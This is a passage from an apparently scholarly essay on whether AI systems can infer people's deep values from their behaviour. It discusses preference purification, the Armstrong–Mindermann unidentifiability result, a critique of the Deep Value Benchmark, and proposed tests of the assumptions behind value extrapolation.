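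Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have a fixed set of preferences to find. They describe four layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identities to abstract values. All four change, and people form their preferences partly by acting, using tools and answering questions. An AI that asked Mara every night whether she endorsed her scrolling might teach her to disapprove of it. Yudkowsky had a related worry. He suggested that the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies.

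Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how AI changes people's preferences, instead of trying to satisfy their current preferences. One of their conditions is that people should reflectively endorse the changes, but an app that changed people's desires might also change what they endorse.

### The rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists try something similar on a smaller scale. When people's choices are inconsistent, these economists try to work out what people would have chosen without errors of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent, with consistent preferences about everything, trapped inside a "psychological shell" that distorts those preferences when the person chooses.

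In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and could sell it back, while others could choose either a mug or money. The sellers typically valued the mug at $7.12 and the choosers at $3.12. Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show which valuation is mistaken. By contrast, a household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity has clearly made a mistake, because the cheaper tariff is better. Yudkowsky's diamond example is like the electricity case, since a plain fact shows that Fred chose wrongly. Mara's choice between her book and her phone is more like the mug case.

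To test the idea of an inner agent, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who visits a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. They argue that this knowledge may still not tell him which is better overall. If it doesn't, he makes no error by taking whichever catches his eye. He could force himself to form a preference, but he would be making it up, and it is hard to see how it could have been hidden in Joe all along.

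Infante and colleagues argue that slow, reflective thinking probably evolved as an addition to older, automatic processes, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to make every decision by itself. This counts against identifying the inner agent with reflective thinking, as a defender might, and against Muehlhauser and Helm's hidden utility function.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purifying preferences without assuming an inner agent. It defines purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes were consistent, whatever process produced them. It recounts Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar, and regrets it afterwards. Hausman thinks we can tell, without a theory of her inner workings, that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational. Infante and colleagues replied to Hausman in *On the Econ within* (2016),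 acknowledging that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

Defining purified preferences by consistency is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but people can usually become consistent in more than one way. The woman could stop bingeing, or she could care a little less about her health and stop regretting the binges. To prefer the first, we have to give her regret more weight than her appetite, and the claim that motivation divides into deep and base goals was supposed to justify doing that.

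The criticism does less damage to Yudkowsky's proposal than to preference purification, because the AI is supposed to leave options open where the extrapolation gives no clear answer. It could let Joe have whatever is at the front of the display. But if reasons often fail to settle a choice, as with SuperReasoner, a cautious AI would have little to act on. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* points out that some economists infer what is good for people by assuming that the preferences that matter do not vary with context, while others rely on "consumer sovereignty", roughly the idea that people are the best judges of their own good. The designer of an extrapolation model would have to choose between these approaches if Joe reflected fully and still took whatever was at the front.

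### Different values, same behaviour

Infante and colleagues also describe a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed for choosing treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's earlier answers to questions about risky treatments, but they are inconsistent. An analyst fits a model in which the patient gives losses more weight than gains and misjudges probabilities. The analyst then removes both distortions from the model and calculates what the patient would choose. If the patient really cares more about avoiding losses than about making gains, the correction removes one of his values.

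What people do depends on what they value and on how they turn their values into choices. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that, for any set of values, some way of choosing would produce exactly the behaviour we observe. Watching people for longer therefore can't tell us which combination of values and way of choosing is right.

Suppose Mara scrolls on 70 per cent of nights and reads on the rest. The odds of scrolling are 0.7/0.3, and the natural logarithm of that, the log-odds, is about 0.85. A simple model of her choice is

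log-odds of scrolling = value of scrolling − value of reading + bias towards scrolling

Any value difference and bias that add up to 0.85 will fit. Here are two possibilities:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scrolling minus value of reading | −1.00 | 0.85 |
| Bias towards scrolling | 1.85 | 0 |
| Predicted scrolling now | 70% of nights | 70% of nights |
| Why she says she would rather read | She values reading more | She wants approval |
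| Predicted scrolling without the bias | 27% of nights | 70% of nights |

In Model A, Mara wants to read, but a strong bias leads her to scroll on her phone instead. In Model B, she is happy scrolling and says she wants to read because her friends like to hear it. An AI that wanted to help her would lock the phone if it believed Model A and leave it alone if it believed Model B.

Choosing the simpler model doesn't solve the problem. Model B is the simpler explanation of the nightly choices because it doesn't include a bias, but that is a poor reason to decide that Mara is insincere. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some of the simplest explanations of behaviour are absurd, such as that people value exactly what they do, or that they always try to do the opposite of what they value. If reading were worth 0.85 more to Mara and she always tried to act against her values, she would also scroll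 on 70 per cent of nights.

Further observations help only if we make assumptions about what they mean. If Mara secretly bought a lock for her phone, Model B would look less likely, because people who want approval usually want someone to notice. But someone defending Model B could say that she was trying to please an imaginary audience. Her behaviour wouldn't rule out that explanation, so we would be rejecting it because of what we believe about people in general.

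Brain data have a similar limit. Muehlhauser and Helm note that an earlier algorithm treated inconsistent choices as random departures from a person's true values, and they propose attributing them to the brain's other valuation systems instead. Neuroscientists might identify which system produced Mara's choice on Tuesday, but someone would still have to decide which system's values to count as hers.

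Armstrong and Mindermann leave open that people's values can be known, but say that researchers need normative assumptions, which they can't derive from observation alone. One such assumption might be that when people privately and calmly regret something they keep doing, the regret reflects their values and the behaviour reflects a bias. This is close to the claim that motivation divides into deep and base goals, so designers who rely on endorsement are using that claim as a premise. They would be doing the same if they relied on endorsement to choose between a recommender trained on people's ideal preferences and one trained on their actual preferences. Evidence can make the premise more or less reasonable, but more data on what Mara does at night can't replace it.

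### A benchmark for deep values

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models attribute people's choices to deep values or shallow preferences. It defines deep values in Frankfurt's terms, as things people want to want on reflection, and shallow preferences as things people simply want.

In each test, a model reads up to 40 choices that a user made between two AI assistants. For example, one assistant avoids harming others and speaks formally, the other corrects past errors and speaks informally, and the user always chooses the first. The researchers then swap the styles and ask the model which assistant the user would choose. The score is the proportion of the model's answers that follow the value instead of the style.

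Nine models scored 0.30 on average, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the deep value raised the average to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

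The value and the style always occurred together in the examples, so both explained the user's choices perfectly, just as Models A and B both explain Mara's. The low scores therefore show which explanation the models use when both fit the data equally well, not that the models misread the evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one. Their studies with human participants don't provide a score for comparison, because the people who predicted users' choices knew in advance which value each user preferred.

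To check the distinction, the researchers asked 28 people whether pairs of options differed in deep values or in shallow preferences. Excluding neutral answers, the participants agreed with the researchers 70 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent of the time after the researchers had selected the shallow preferences for the benchmark. This seems to support the claim that people can tell deep goals from base ones.

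The benchmark can't separate depth from moral content. Its 11 deep values are all moral or social, such as justice, honesty, tradition and concern for everyone's welfare, while the researchers had asked GPT-4o for shallow preferences that were morally neutral. The raters also read a definition saying that differences in deep values cause moral disagreement. They could therefore have done well just by asking whether an item sounded moral, and people tend to see moral traits as deep anyway.

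The shallow preferences also don't resemble disowned desires, since someone who likes informal language probably doesn't want to stop liking it. A better test would include non-moral desires that people endorse, such as Mara's love of novels, and moral feelings they would rather not have, such as Jim's sympathy for equality. To do well on it, a model would have to predict what each person endorses rather than which option sounds more admirable.

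### Tests of each assumption

No extrapolation model needs all the assumptions below. The first assumption is more important for a model that discards desires people disown than for one that lets every desire change. Only a model that combines many people's wishes needs the assumption about agreement.

| Assumption | Result that would support it | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| People can sort their desires into endorsed and disowned ones | Different questions, asked on different days, put each person's desires into the same two groups | The groups change with the wording, or most desires fall in between |
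| A person's judgement can hold still while an urge changes | Patients keep the opinion of an urge that they recorded before a drug strengthened or weakened it | Their opinions change along with the urge |
| Endorsement is more than talk | People privately restrict desires they disown, but not equally strong ones they accept | The difference disappears when nobody is watching |
| Reflection leads to a stable answer | People who hear the same arguments in opposite orders end up agreeing | The two groups settle on different views |
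| What counts as deep does not depend on the judge | Observers with opposed moral views pick the same desires as the person does | Observers pick the desires they approve of |
| People's wishes to be better would agree | People in many cultures privately name compatible changes they would make to themselves | Many people name no changes, or name ones that would increase conflict |
| Removing errors leaves definite preferences | Well-informed people with plenty of time choose the same option however it is displayed | The display still decides their choices |
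| Calm, private regret identifies biases | People who regret a habit still reject it after learning more, and are glad when it has gone | They come to accept the habit, or miss it when it has gone |
| AI models can learn what a person endorses | Models predict endorsed hobbies as well as they predict endorsed moral values | Models succeed only when the endorsed option is also the more moral one |
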